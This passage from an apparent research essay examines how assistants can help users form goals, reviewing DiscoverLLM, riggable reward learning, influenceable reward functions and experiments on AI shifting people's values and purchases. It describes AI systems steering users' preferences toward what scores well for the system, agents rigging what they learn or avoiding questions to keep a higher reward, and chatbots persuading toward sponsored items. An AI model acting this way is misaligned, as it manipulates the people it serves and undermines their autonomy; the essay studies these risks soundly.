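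Shankar and colleagues did not test whether grading reveals standards that people already have or whether people fit their standards to the outputs they see. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to grade either a careful or a sloppy batch of outputs first, then having everyone grade the same new batch. If grading only reveals existing standards, the two groups should come to agree. If people fit their standards to what they have seen, those who started with the sloppy batch should be more lenient. But some leniency might still be sensible, because they would also have learned from that batch how well they could expect a model to do.

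Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted them to particular outputs. A new model produces different outputs, which could lead people to revise their criteria again. Shankar and colleagues compare this with teachers who revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work. The comparison is reasonable, but the study cannot show what would happen over months, because its nine participants worked for an hour and most did not do a further round of revision.

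Drift causes trouble even if it eventually stops. An output in which four of the five entities are proper nouns fails if all of them must be and passes if most must be. If a developer grades one such output before changing her mind and another afterwards, no check based on the share of proper nouns can match both grades. She has to grade the early outputs again, as some participants did.

One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. This consistency would make the participant appear more reliable on a test that repeated items, even though the marks no longer reflected what the participant thought.

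### Questions that the user cannot answer

People who use a language model to make something face much the same circle. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The model writes one in a neutral, formal tone. She feels it is wrong but can't say why, and asks for "maybe a unique tone". The model asks what type, and she replies that she isn't sure, just something different. Its next essay is too emotional, and the toned-down version is too distant. After several more turns, she realises she wants an essay that reveals a lot about her but is emotionally restrained.

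The question about tone was polite and relevant, but she couldn't answer it because she didn't yet know what tone she wanted. The drafts gave her something to react to. One was too emotional and the other too distant, which helped her notice that she had been treating openness and emotion as the same thing. She wanted to be open about what had happened without sounding emotional. A model that had identified this possibility could have helped her see it sooner by offering two short openings, one that revealed a lot in a flat tone and one that was emotional but revealed little.

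Clarifying questions work well when the user has an answer ready. If someone asks when a film came out and two films have the same title, she almost certainly knows which one she means, and two long replies would waste her time. A question can also help a user with an unsettled goal if it offers something definite. "Would you like it to be revealing but restrained?" might have helped the essay writer as much as a draft. So offering her a concrete possibility matters more than whether the model does it with a question or a draft.

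Many systems that ask questions assume that the user has a complete goal but hasn't mentioned all of it. Wu and colleagues trained one such system, CollabLLM, introduced in 2025, in conversations with simulated users and rewarded replies according to how the conversation went afterwards. In its document-writing task, the simulated user has a finished article in mind and only needs to describe it. Kim and colleagues instead set out to train models for users who cannot yet describe what they want, drawing on research such as Dorst and Cross's study of designers.

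### A simulated user with a tree of intents

Nobody can directly observe how far a real user's goal has developed, so Kim and colleagues built a simulated user. Its intents, which are requirements for the finished piece, are arranged in trees from general to specific. In one example, the user wants a poem that includes an animal. Below "an animal" is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors".

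The researchers built the trees backwards from finished work such as stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the specific requirements that a piece met, made them more general in several steps, and arranged the results into trees. A typical piece had about 27 intents in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the links and judged that about 86 per cent connected two intents concerning the same aspect of the work.

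At the start, the simulated user knows only a few of the most general intents. The simulator updates what she knows after each of the assistant's replies.

1. It considers only intents directly below ones that she has already discovered. She can't discover "a cat" before "a pet".
2. If the reply satisfies one of these intents or asks about it directly, she discovers it.
3. If the reply offers something related but different, such as a dog when the hidden intent is a cat, it counts as a near miss. Each near miss adds 0.25 to a score. When the score passes a threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered.
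4. She then answers using only what she knows. She can ask for a discovered intent outright, but can only hint at an emerging one, for instance by suggesting "maybe a smaller animal".

Each intent gets a random threshold between 0 and 1, because some preferences are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the threshold for "a cat" is 0.4. A reply that offers a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, so the intent becomes emerging and the threshold resets to 0.4. A later reply that offers only a parrot scores 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 0.15. After one more near miss, she realises that she wants a cat. If the assistant had only asked "What kind of pet?", without offering alternatives, she would have been no closer to an answer.

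The assistant's reward for a reply is

new intents discovered − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1)

where length is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A reply of 650 tokens that leads the user to two new intents earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a long reply that uncovers something never scores worse than a short one that uncovers nothing. In one later stage of training, the researchers allowed 500 tokens before the penalty began.

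The researchers used this reward to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At every turn, two other language models each replied to the simulated user, and the researchers chose the reply with the higher reward. They trained Llama and Qwen to imitate the chosen replies and then to favour them over the rejected ones. They then trained Qwen further by rewarding its own replies.

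### Results with simulated users

Kim and colleagues compared the trained models with the original ones, both with and without instructions to help users find out what they want, and with CollabLLM, which is also based on Llama. Each conversation lasted five turns. The table shows the percentage of intents that the simulated users discovered, counting only intents that some but not all of the models uncovered. The DiscoverLLM figures are for the version of each model that went through every stage of training.

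| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with instructions | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama with DiscoverLLM training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with instructions | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with DiscoverLLM training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

The training helped in five of the six comparisons. It made no difference to Llama in technical writing, where the trained model varied features that nearly all news articles share instead of getting them right first. The gains elsewhere are moderate. The rise from 38.2 to 42.4 in creative writing is the 11 per cent improvement the researchers report.

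The finished work did not always meet the intents that users discovered. Another language model judged the final pieces against the most specific intents. In creative writing, the Llama in the table met 28.4 per cent of these, and the untrained Llama met 30.0 per cent. A version trained only to imitate the winning replies met 33.4 per cent, although its users discovered slightly less. No model reached 40 per cent in any task.

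The original Qwen mostly kept revising a single draft, while the version trained only to imitate often offered alternatives turn after turn. The most successful version switched between revising and offering alternatives. In one conversation, the user was vaguely unhappy with a story's setting, and the original Qwen changed small details. The trained model proposed three different directions, and the user realised she wanted a cyberpunk story about stolen technology.

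The instructions helped Qwen and hurt Llama. According to Kim and colleagues, Llama mainly asked clarifying questions in response, while Qwen offered concrete options. They explain CollabLLM's scores in the same way. But they designed the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions, so this part of the result mostly shows that the simulator works as intended. It doesn't show how often real people can't answer them.

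A fairer test used the kind of simulated user CollabLLM was built for, one with a complete article in mind. DiscoverLLM's final documents were closer to that article than CollabLLM's, scoring 0.274 against 0.214 on a standard measure of text overlap. So the training seems to help even when the goal is fully formed, perhaps because drafts get information out of a user as well as questions do. DiscoverLLM also kept its advantage in the main experiments when the researchers used a different language model to play the user or changed some of the rules for discovering intents. All these tests still simulated a user whose complete goal exists from the start.

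### What 75 people thought of it

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with an assistant. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the original Qwen, Qwen with instructions, or a version with DiscoverLLM training. On average, people who used the trained version were more satisfied with the conversation and the finished piece, and they spent less time. They were already happier by the third turn.

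Some of the differences were small. The share of people who rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10 was 84 per cent with the trained version, 80 per cent with the original and 72 per cent with the instructed one. If the three groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained version beat the original by one person. The study did not include CollabLLM, so we don't know how real users would have compared it with the trained version.

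Some participants commented that the trained model knew what they needed or "anticipated what I was thinking". Participants would be likely to say this whether the model had uncovered their hidden goals or they had started with no particular idea and adopted an attractive suggestion, so the comments don't show which happened. Others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that the model had deleted an idea when asked to adjust it.

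### A goal that is fixed and only grows

In Kim and colleagues' simulator, every intent exists before the conversation begins, and the user only has to become aware of it. The researchers describe these intents as not yet formed, but in the terms used here they are hidden goals. They acknowledge that they model discovery and not construction, and that real users may start without any direction and form their intents entirely during the conversation.

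The difference affects what the assistant learns to do. The hidden intents come from a finished piece that somebody else wrote, and many other pieces would have suited the same opening request. If that piece was about a cat, a superb poem about a dog is only a near miss, and the simulated user keeps asking for something else. A real person who had asked for "a poem with an animal in it" might be delighted by the dog poem, and she may have had no particular animal in mind when she asked.

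The simulated user also only adds to her goal. She never gives up an intent once she has discovered it, so the assistant is never rewarded for helping her drop a requirement. Many of the revisions in earlier sections involved dropping a requirement. The tenant, for example, had to stop insisting on silence before she could be content on a busy street. An assistant trained on simulated users like this one would have helped her specify in more detail the silence she wanted.

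As evidence that this simplification is harmless, Kim and colleagues report that only 4 of the 75 conversations with real people contained a true reversal, such as asking for free verse and then for rhyme. They checked only the cases that a language model had flagged, so they could have missed some. More importantly, the task took about 15 minutes on average and little depended on it, and people have far more reason to abandon a requirement after living with the result for a year.

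The reward also gives every newly discovered intent equal weight, so discovering two minor details scores higher than discovering the one that matters most to the user. It counts a user who is happy to leave something open as not having been helped enough. In a writing task this might add a few turns to the conversation, but someone planning a holiday could end up with a precise itinerary when she would have preferred to decide on the day.

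### Trials that teach the assistant

DiscoverLLM rewards an assistant for what the user learns. Other methods choose each trial partly for what the assistant will learn about the goal. A common approach scores each option by adding how much the user will probably like it to its expected information gain, the amount her reaction is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty.

Suppose the letting agent thinks the tenant is equally likely to need silence all day or only at night. He can show her a house that is always silent or a flat that is noisy until evening. She has a 90 per cent chance of liking the house in either case. Her chance of liking the flat is 90 per cent if she needs silence only at night and 10 per cent if she needs it all day.

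The house is the safer choice, with a 90 per cent chance of success against 50 per cent for the flat. But her reaction to the house will tell him nothing about which kind of quiet she needs, while her reaction to the flat is worth about 0.53 bits, where 1 bit would settle the question completely. If he counts each bit as worth w, he should show her the flat when

0.5 + 0.53w > 0.9

which means when w is more than about 0.75. A high value makes sense if he has many more homes to show her and can use what he learns. If she has to sign a lease tomorrow, he should show her the house.

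This calculation would have helped the agent avoid closing her file after finding her a silent house. But like the models of learners with a fixed reward, it assumes that one of his two descriptions of her is already true. If she makes up her mind while in the flat, he will record her decision as what she wanted before she came.

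## When help in finding a goal becomes influence over it

If the tenant makes up her mind while looking at the noisy flat, the letting agent has misdated her decision and may also have influenced it, because he chose which home to show her. When her goal is indeterminate, whoever arranges the viewings may partly settle it. If her goal had already been fixed but hidden, a bad choice of viewings could have wasted her time or misled him, but it would not have changed which homes suited her.

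### What a helper gains from the order of options

Suppose an automated assistant has two homes to show her, A and B, and she will come to prefer whichever she sees first with probability 0.8. The assistant scores 1 if it satisfies a preference for A but only 0.6 if it satisfies a preference for B, perhaps because homes like B are scarce and it can only find a poor match. Its expected scores are

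A first: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

B first: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

An assistant that maximises satisfaction of her final preference will therefore show her A first. It can do this without its designers intending it and without telling her anything false. She will probably end up wanting A, get it, and rate the service highly.

If she had a hidden goal and was equally likely to prefer either home, the assistant would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 in either order, so it would gain nothing by steering her. DiscoverLLM's simulated users have hidden goals, so tests with them can't show whether an assistant would steer real people whose intents form as they talk.

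Whether the steering is bad for the tenant depends on what the scores measure. Showing her A first may help her if they measure how happy she would be in each home, but if they measure what is easy or profitable to supply, the assistant has changed her wishes to fit the homes it has to offer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences.

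The assistant can't avoid influencing her, since it has to show her one of the homes first. If it tossed a coin to decide which, it would no longer favour A, but the home she ended up wanting would probably still depend on the toss.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem, building on Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's earlier work on agents that tamper with the feedback they learn from. It models an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to score well on it. Such an agent may be able to score higher by influencing what it learns than by acting on what it has learned.

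The main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer the parent gives. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 by a banker's standards, and being a doctor brings 1 by a doctor's standards. The child can ask either parent, and there are three cases.

- The parents are sure to agree, though the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one reveals an answer that was already there.
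- The mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, by acting differently, the reward function it will learn on average. Only the case with the banker mother and doctor father is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal the reward function but not affect it. Formally, this requires

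P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history can change how likely the agent thinks each environment is. But P(R | μ), the probability of a reward function in a given environment, doesn't depend on anything the agent does. Only the case in which the parents agree fits this formula.

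Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it will be rewarded if its side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The program should still press it, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

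The researchers also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same reward functions on average, if one allows enough possible environments. For instance, when the parents answer independently, the construction sets the true reward to 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both would say "banker". This gives the correct averages, but neither parent recommended that mixture, so the theorem doesn't show that the child had a career goal to discover.

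The assistant that shows homes can rig what it learns by choosing which home to show first. It expects to learn a preference for A with probability 0.8 if it shows A first and 0.2 if it shows B first. The process would be uninfluenceable only if some fact about the tenant settled how likely she is to prefer each home, whatever order she sees them in, and the viewings only revealed that fact.

Her tendency to prefer whichever home she sees first doesn't favour A or B until somebody picks an order, just as the child's parents don't favour a career until the child picks a parent. The figure of 0.8 could come from a population in which 20 per cent of tenants always prefer A, 20 per cent always prefer B, and 60 per cent prefer whichever home they see first. The assistant would discover the preferences of the settled 40 per cent and help to create those of the rest. Since it sees each tenant respond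 to only one order, it could not tell which it had done.

An agent that can rig its learning may even act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother took 1 point from the child in either career, the child would still ask her, because the 9 points left for a banker are more than the 1 point available to a doctor. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without asking, it counted the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it could pursue the banker's money and credit itself with 4.9 points. Scored as a doctor, the career both parents would have named, it got −0.1. A letting assistant could similarly gain by not asking the tenant whether she minds damp.

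Armstrong and colleagues proposed making the reward depend on what the agent would have learned if it had behaved in some default way. They compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can forge a different message, but that won't change what people would have written. In the simulations, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

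This prevents the agent from seeking out a convenient answer, but only because the designers have chosen the mother for it. An assistant could also aim at whatever the tenant would have come to prefer if she had searched alone. But she would still have seen one home first, perhaps because of an advertisement, and the advertiser would then have the influence that the assistant gave up. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing improper influence over an assistant may therefore prevent people from correcting it.

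### Which of a person's preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people's preferences change and that AI systems help to change them. The usual model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for each action's outcomes, and one reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The paper calls this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

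In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Showing them the first time scores −100 by his present preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100 by his new preferences. Bob now would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. No behavior is best by both sets of preferences, so the system's designers have to decide which of them count.

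The table sets out the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge the system | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | His earlier objections don't count, so the system may use any influence he ends up approving |
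| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | It can lock in early preferences or make him miserable by later ones |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help him develop better preferences, and may still influence him badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
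| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring all later rewards | The system overlooks delayed harm and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Often only inaction is acceptable |

The assistant that shows A to the tenant first is maximising final reward. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because people judge a model's output after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to maximising real-time reward. With Bob, that objective favours conspiracy theories once the system looks at least three steps ahead, because the later gains then outweigh the initial loss.

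Going by a person's initial preferences doesn't always remove an AI assistant's incentive to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate being one. His initial preferences imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

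Making the system more short-sighted does not always help either. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to change someone slowly, but it will still choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the reader's trust later. Looking further ahead would let the system account for that loss of trust, but would also make slow manipulation worthwhile.

Under ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, a system may act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it should choose one that no alternative beats by some of those preferences without being worse by others. This rule protects Bob, but only by forbidding the system to do anything. The researchers admit it is often too cautious. Designers must also define inaction, which is awkward for an assistant that has to list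 homes in some order.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with symphonies, Bob is much like the music student, who is bored at first and devoted later. Unlike Bob, though, she wants to change. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent that difference directly, because its reward functions evaluate what happens to a person but not the change from one set of preferences to another.

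The model also gives the person a definite reward function at every moment. It can represent the tenant as undecided between A and B, but it must still give each home a number before she has a view. Later approaches that judge the whole course of an interaction don't necessarily avoid this. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes one by Klassen and colleagues that considers how satisfied each party is over a series of outputs. Someone must still decide how much the tenant's satisfaction at each stage should count.

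### Conditions on acceptable influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD always permits inaction and would often recommend it. They think AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so designers should govern how preferences develop instead of trying to leave them alone. On their account, a person has several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals to commitments and values. The layers can conflict, and all of them change.

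Kanwal and Tran's model separates what a system does from how it presents things, such as the order of options. They hold designers responsible for the effects of the presentation too, because designers usually control it. The system should try to improve the person's well-being over time, as best it can estimate that well-being, while meeting five conditions.

1. Inner coherence: it should not cause too much conflict between the layers, as when someone works to support a family and has no time left for it.
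2. Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end of the period, the person should not object too strongly to how things went.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: the system should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

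Showing the tenant home A first easily meets three of these. She is not in conflict with herself, she ends up glad to have A, and nobody has told her anything false. Empowerment gives her some protection, because it would favour letting her see B properly, and perhaps try both homes, before she signs a lease. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for how much choice the system should preserve, and she must eventually give up one of the homes.

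Bounded influence directly limits how much the assistant can steer her. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of preferring A when the order is random, which is the baseline, and an 80 per cent chance when A is always shown first. If the designers allow a change of up to 20 percentage points, the assistant would still steer her to that limit by showing A first five times out of six. Her chance of preferring A would then be 70 per cent, and the assistant's expected score would be 0.88.

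Kanwal and Tran's measure of influence can also miss large changes in a person's preferences, because it compares her expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under the baseline. Suppose a single number represents her view on some political question, and she would otherwise be in the middle. If the system is equally likely to make her a fanatic on either side, her expected view is still in the middle, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would avoid this. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, which baseline to use, and where to set all the limits.

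The choice of baseline matters most. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and comparison with a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when the person's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. But judging a preference harmful requires a standard other than how it arose.

### Who judges the influence, and when

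Reflective endorsement lets the person judge for herself at the end of the period. This respects her, but the system may have helped form the preferences she judges by. A contented cult recruit would pass the test as easily as a music student. By choosing what to show her, the system may also lead her to pick an option, and the act of picking it could itself make her like it a little more.

The result also depends on when the period ends. The tenant might have approved of the country house on the day she moved in and objected to it a month later. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could ask for endorsement over a stretch of time instead. That would detect her later objection to the country house, but it wouldn't help with the choice between A and B if she would have stayed content with either.

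Giving the person's earlier self a veto causes the opposite problem. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. She can never change her mind if the assistant always follows her first instruction, but she can't get help with her willpower if it always follows the latest one.

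It seems better to ask people beforehand what kinds of change they would welcome, which they can answer without knowing what they will end up wanting. The music student has asked for the change in her case, while Bob would refuse it in his. But the tenant can't agree to an effect of viewing order that she has never heard of, so the assistant would have to tell her about it. It could also tell her afterwards which home it showed first and why, and ask whether she wants to look again. The viewings would already have changed her by the time she answered, but she would at least know how.

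Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, judge interactions by authenticity. They consider an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with them. They think each person must discover her values for herself. Their standard works well when an assistant talks the tenant who has always cared about sleep into a flat above a bar. It is less useful for the choice between A and B, because if neither suits her values better, she can choose either without being untrue to herself.

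*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends philosophical dialogue in the Socratic tradition as a way to change people's views while preserving their autonomy. It contrasts this with rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for some purpose. A good questioner leaves the conclusion to the other person but still chooses which considerations to raise, and in what order. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI agents that could distinguish legitimate support from manipulation, and acknowledges that making them reliable will take much more research.

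### Measured effects on people

There is some evidence that an AI system can affect what people care about even when it avoids giving advice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values.

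Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal values such as achievement and less to social ones such as caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 1-to-6 scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the shift had almost disappeared. How people rated the model did not predict how much they shifted, so asking users whether they liked a conversation would not detect the effect. The experiment didn't include conversations with a human, which might have produced the same shift.

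The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change moral judgements had an effect for two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Even a brief shift can matter if someone acts on it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that one short interaction with a robot rarely changes behaviour permanently but can affect decisions that are hard to undo. The tenant might return to her usual priorities by the weekend but have already signed a one-year lease.

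In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how talking to an AI changed people's preference for AI over humans. In two experiments, people said whether they would prefer to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose AI in future, whether or not they had originally wanted it. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

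The experiments assigned people at random, so the conversation probably caused the change, but they don't show what kind of change it was. Someone who had expected an AI to be useless might have discovered that talking to one suited her. The move away from humans is harder to explain as a discovery, since the daily chats taught people nothing new about their friends. Humans may just have looked worse by comparison.

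A shopping experiment comes closest to the example of A and B. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot put them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. That is above the 20 per cent expected by chance, but not significantly more than with the search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2 per cent.

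Order had a much smaller effect here than we would expect from the 0.8 in the example, and what the chatbot said about the books had a much larger one. Many readers probably had fairly settled tastes in books, which would limit the effect of order. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people beforehand made little difference, since 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues also tried something like the test of telling people afterwards. They offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, so most people who had kept their book still wanted it. This is only weak evidence that they endorsed the persuasion, because little was at stake and the figures include people who had chosen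 unsponsored books.

Users may also reward influence that they would later regret. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approving ratings than usual. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later said things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the risk of distortion rather than actual distortion, because the researchers couldn't see what users valued before the conversations or did afterwards.

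An assistant that remembers its users can also act on preferences they never expressed. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers planted a preference in a model's stored notes about a user. The model then more often told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. With neutral notes, it did this in at most 3 per cent of answers. The study did not test how people responded to the answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information, but several other changes came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised.

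Some preferences seem fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 people who had written down, about 22 months earlier, how they wanted AI models to behave. After being shown their old answers, 92 per cent agreed that the answers still represented them. But people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted and defended answers they had never given, so many might also accept an old answer that they would no longer write.

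None of these experiments followed people with an unsettled goal through a decision they had to live with. To find out whether an assistant discovers such goals or helps to create them, researchers could give people the same homes or courses to consider, randomly vary which ones the assistant presents first, and then let everyone try the alternatives. If the groups still wanted different things a year later, after learning how the assistant had ordered their options, the order would have affected more than their first choice. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would first have to decide whether it is acceptable to influence someone's choice of home to measure the effect.

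## What a value learner should aim at when a goal is not yet settled

A letting assistant that has to show a tenant a flat today can't wait for a study like that. If the tenant has a hidden goal, the assistant can aim at it, but if her goal is indeterminate, the assistant's designers have to choose another target.

### What she would want if she knew more

On one view, a value learner should aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton used this idea to define what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. The second Lonnie would want the first to drink clear fluids, so by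 Railton's definition clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he craves milk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a similar target for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that knows this should give him B.

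Fred and Lonnie are wrong about how to get something they already want. It is less clear what more information would do for a tenant who has not decided whether daytime noise matters. Yudkowsky saw that an extrapolation might give several different results, which he called spread. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this problem is fundamental, because there are many ways to idealise a person and nothing independent of her own values makes one of them correct.

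Suppose that full information includes knowing what it is like to live in each home for a year. The tenant has to live in one before the other. If a year in the country would make her love the country, and a year in town would make her love the town, her final preference might depend on which came first. Her two possible idealised selves would then give her opposite advice, even though both were fully informed.

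Carlsmith has a similar worry about persuasion. A novel might contain no false statements or logical errors but regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too thinks of it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. What he ought to value depends on whether his ideal self has read the novel, and the facts about the novel do not settle whether his ideal self should read it.

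The person's own views about how to reflect might settle how to idealise her. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about homes, and if her views settle the matter, they can never be wrong. Someone who wanted to fix her beliefs at once and never hear another argument would have an ideal self who had done so. Appealing to the views she would hold after idealisation is circular, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the process would not help either. Carlsmith points out that a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

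Supporters of idealisation can reply that most reasonable procedures might produce similar results, though nobody knows whether they would. Carlsmith also considers a safer reply, that the procedures could agree on a good deal even if they disagree about the rest. He doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks. The tenant's ideal selves would probably all reject a flat with damp walls or a landlord who never makes repairs. Carlsmith also accepts a more modest use of idealisation, in which a person improves her judgement in small steps and checks each one before taking the next.

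This makes idealisation useful for ruling things out. An assistant can correct the tenant's factual mistakes and warn her about the damp without deciding what a perfect version of her would be like. But Carlsmith thinks that when her ideal selves disagree about two good homes, she has to choose which to listen to, and that her choice partly creates her values. An assistant that picked one for her would take that choice away from her.

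### Whether feelings are evidence about real values

People often talk as if they discover their values. They say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and found it disappointing. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment theory, took this way of talking almost literally. They proposed that the brain's reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, are evidence about what a person values, and that she revises her beliefs about her values much as she does her other beliefs.

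Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he learns that they are healthy, he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that people find insects disgusting whether or not they have anything against eating them. This gives his disgust another explanation, so he partly discounts it, as he would a reading from a thermometer that he found had been in the sun.

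Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an unfamiliar, computer-generated object shown on television. The object exists nowhere else, yet viewers can learn its shape and predict the next picture. Viewers are right to treat it as one object if that is the most compact way to describe all the pictures. Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in the same sense, provided that a single consistent set of values compactly describes her rewards. They accept that this is an empirical claim and could be false.

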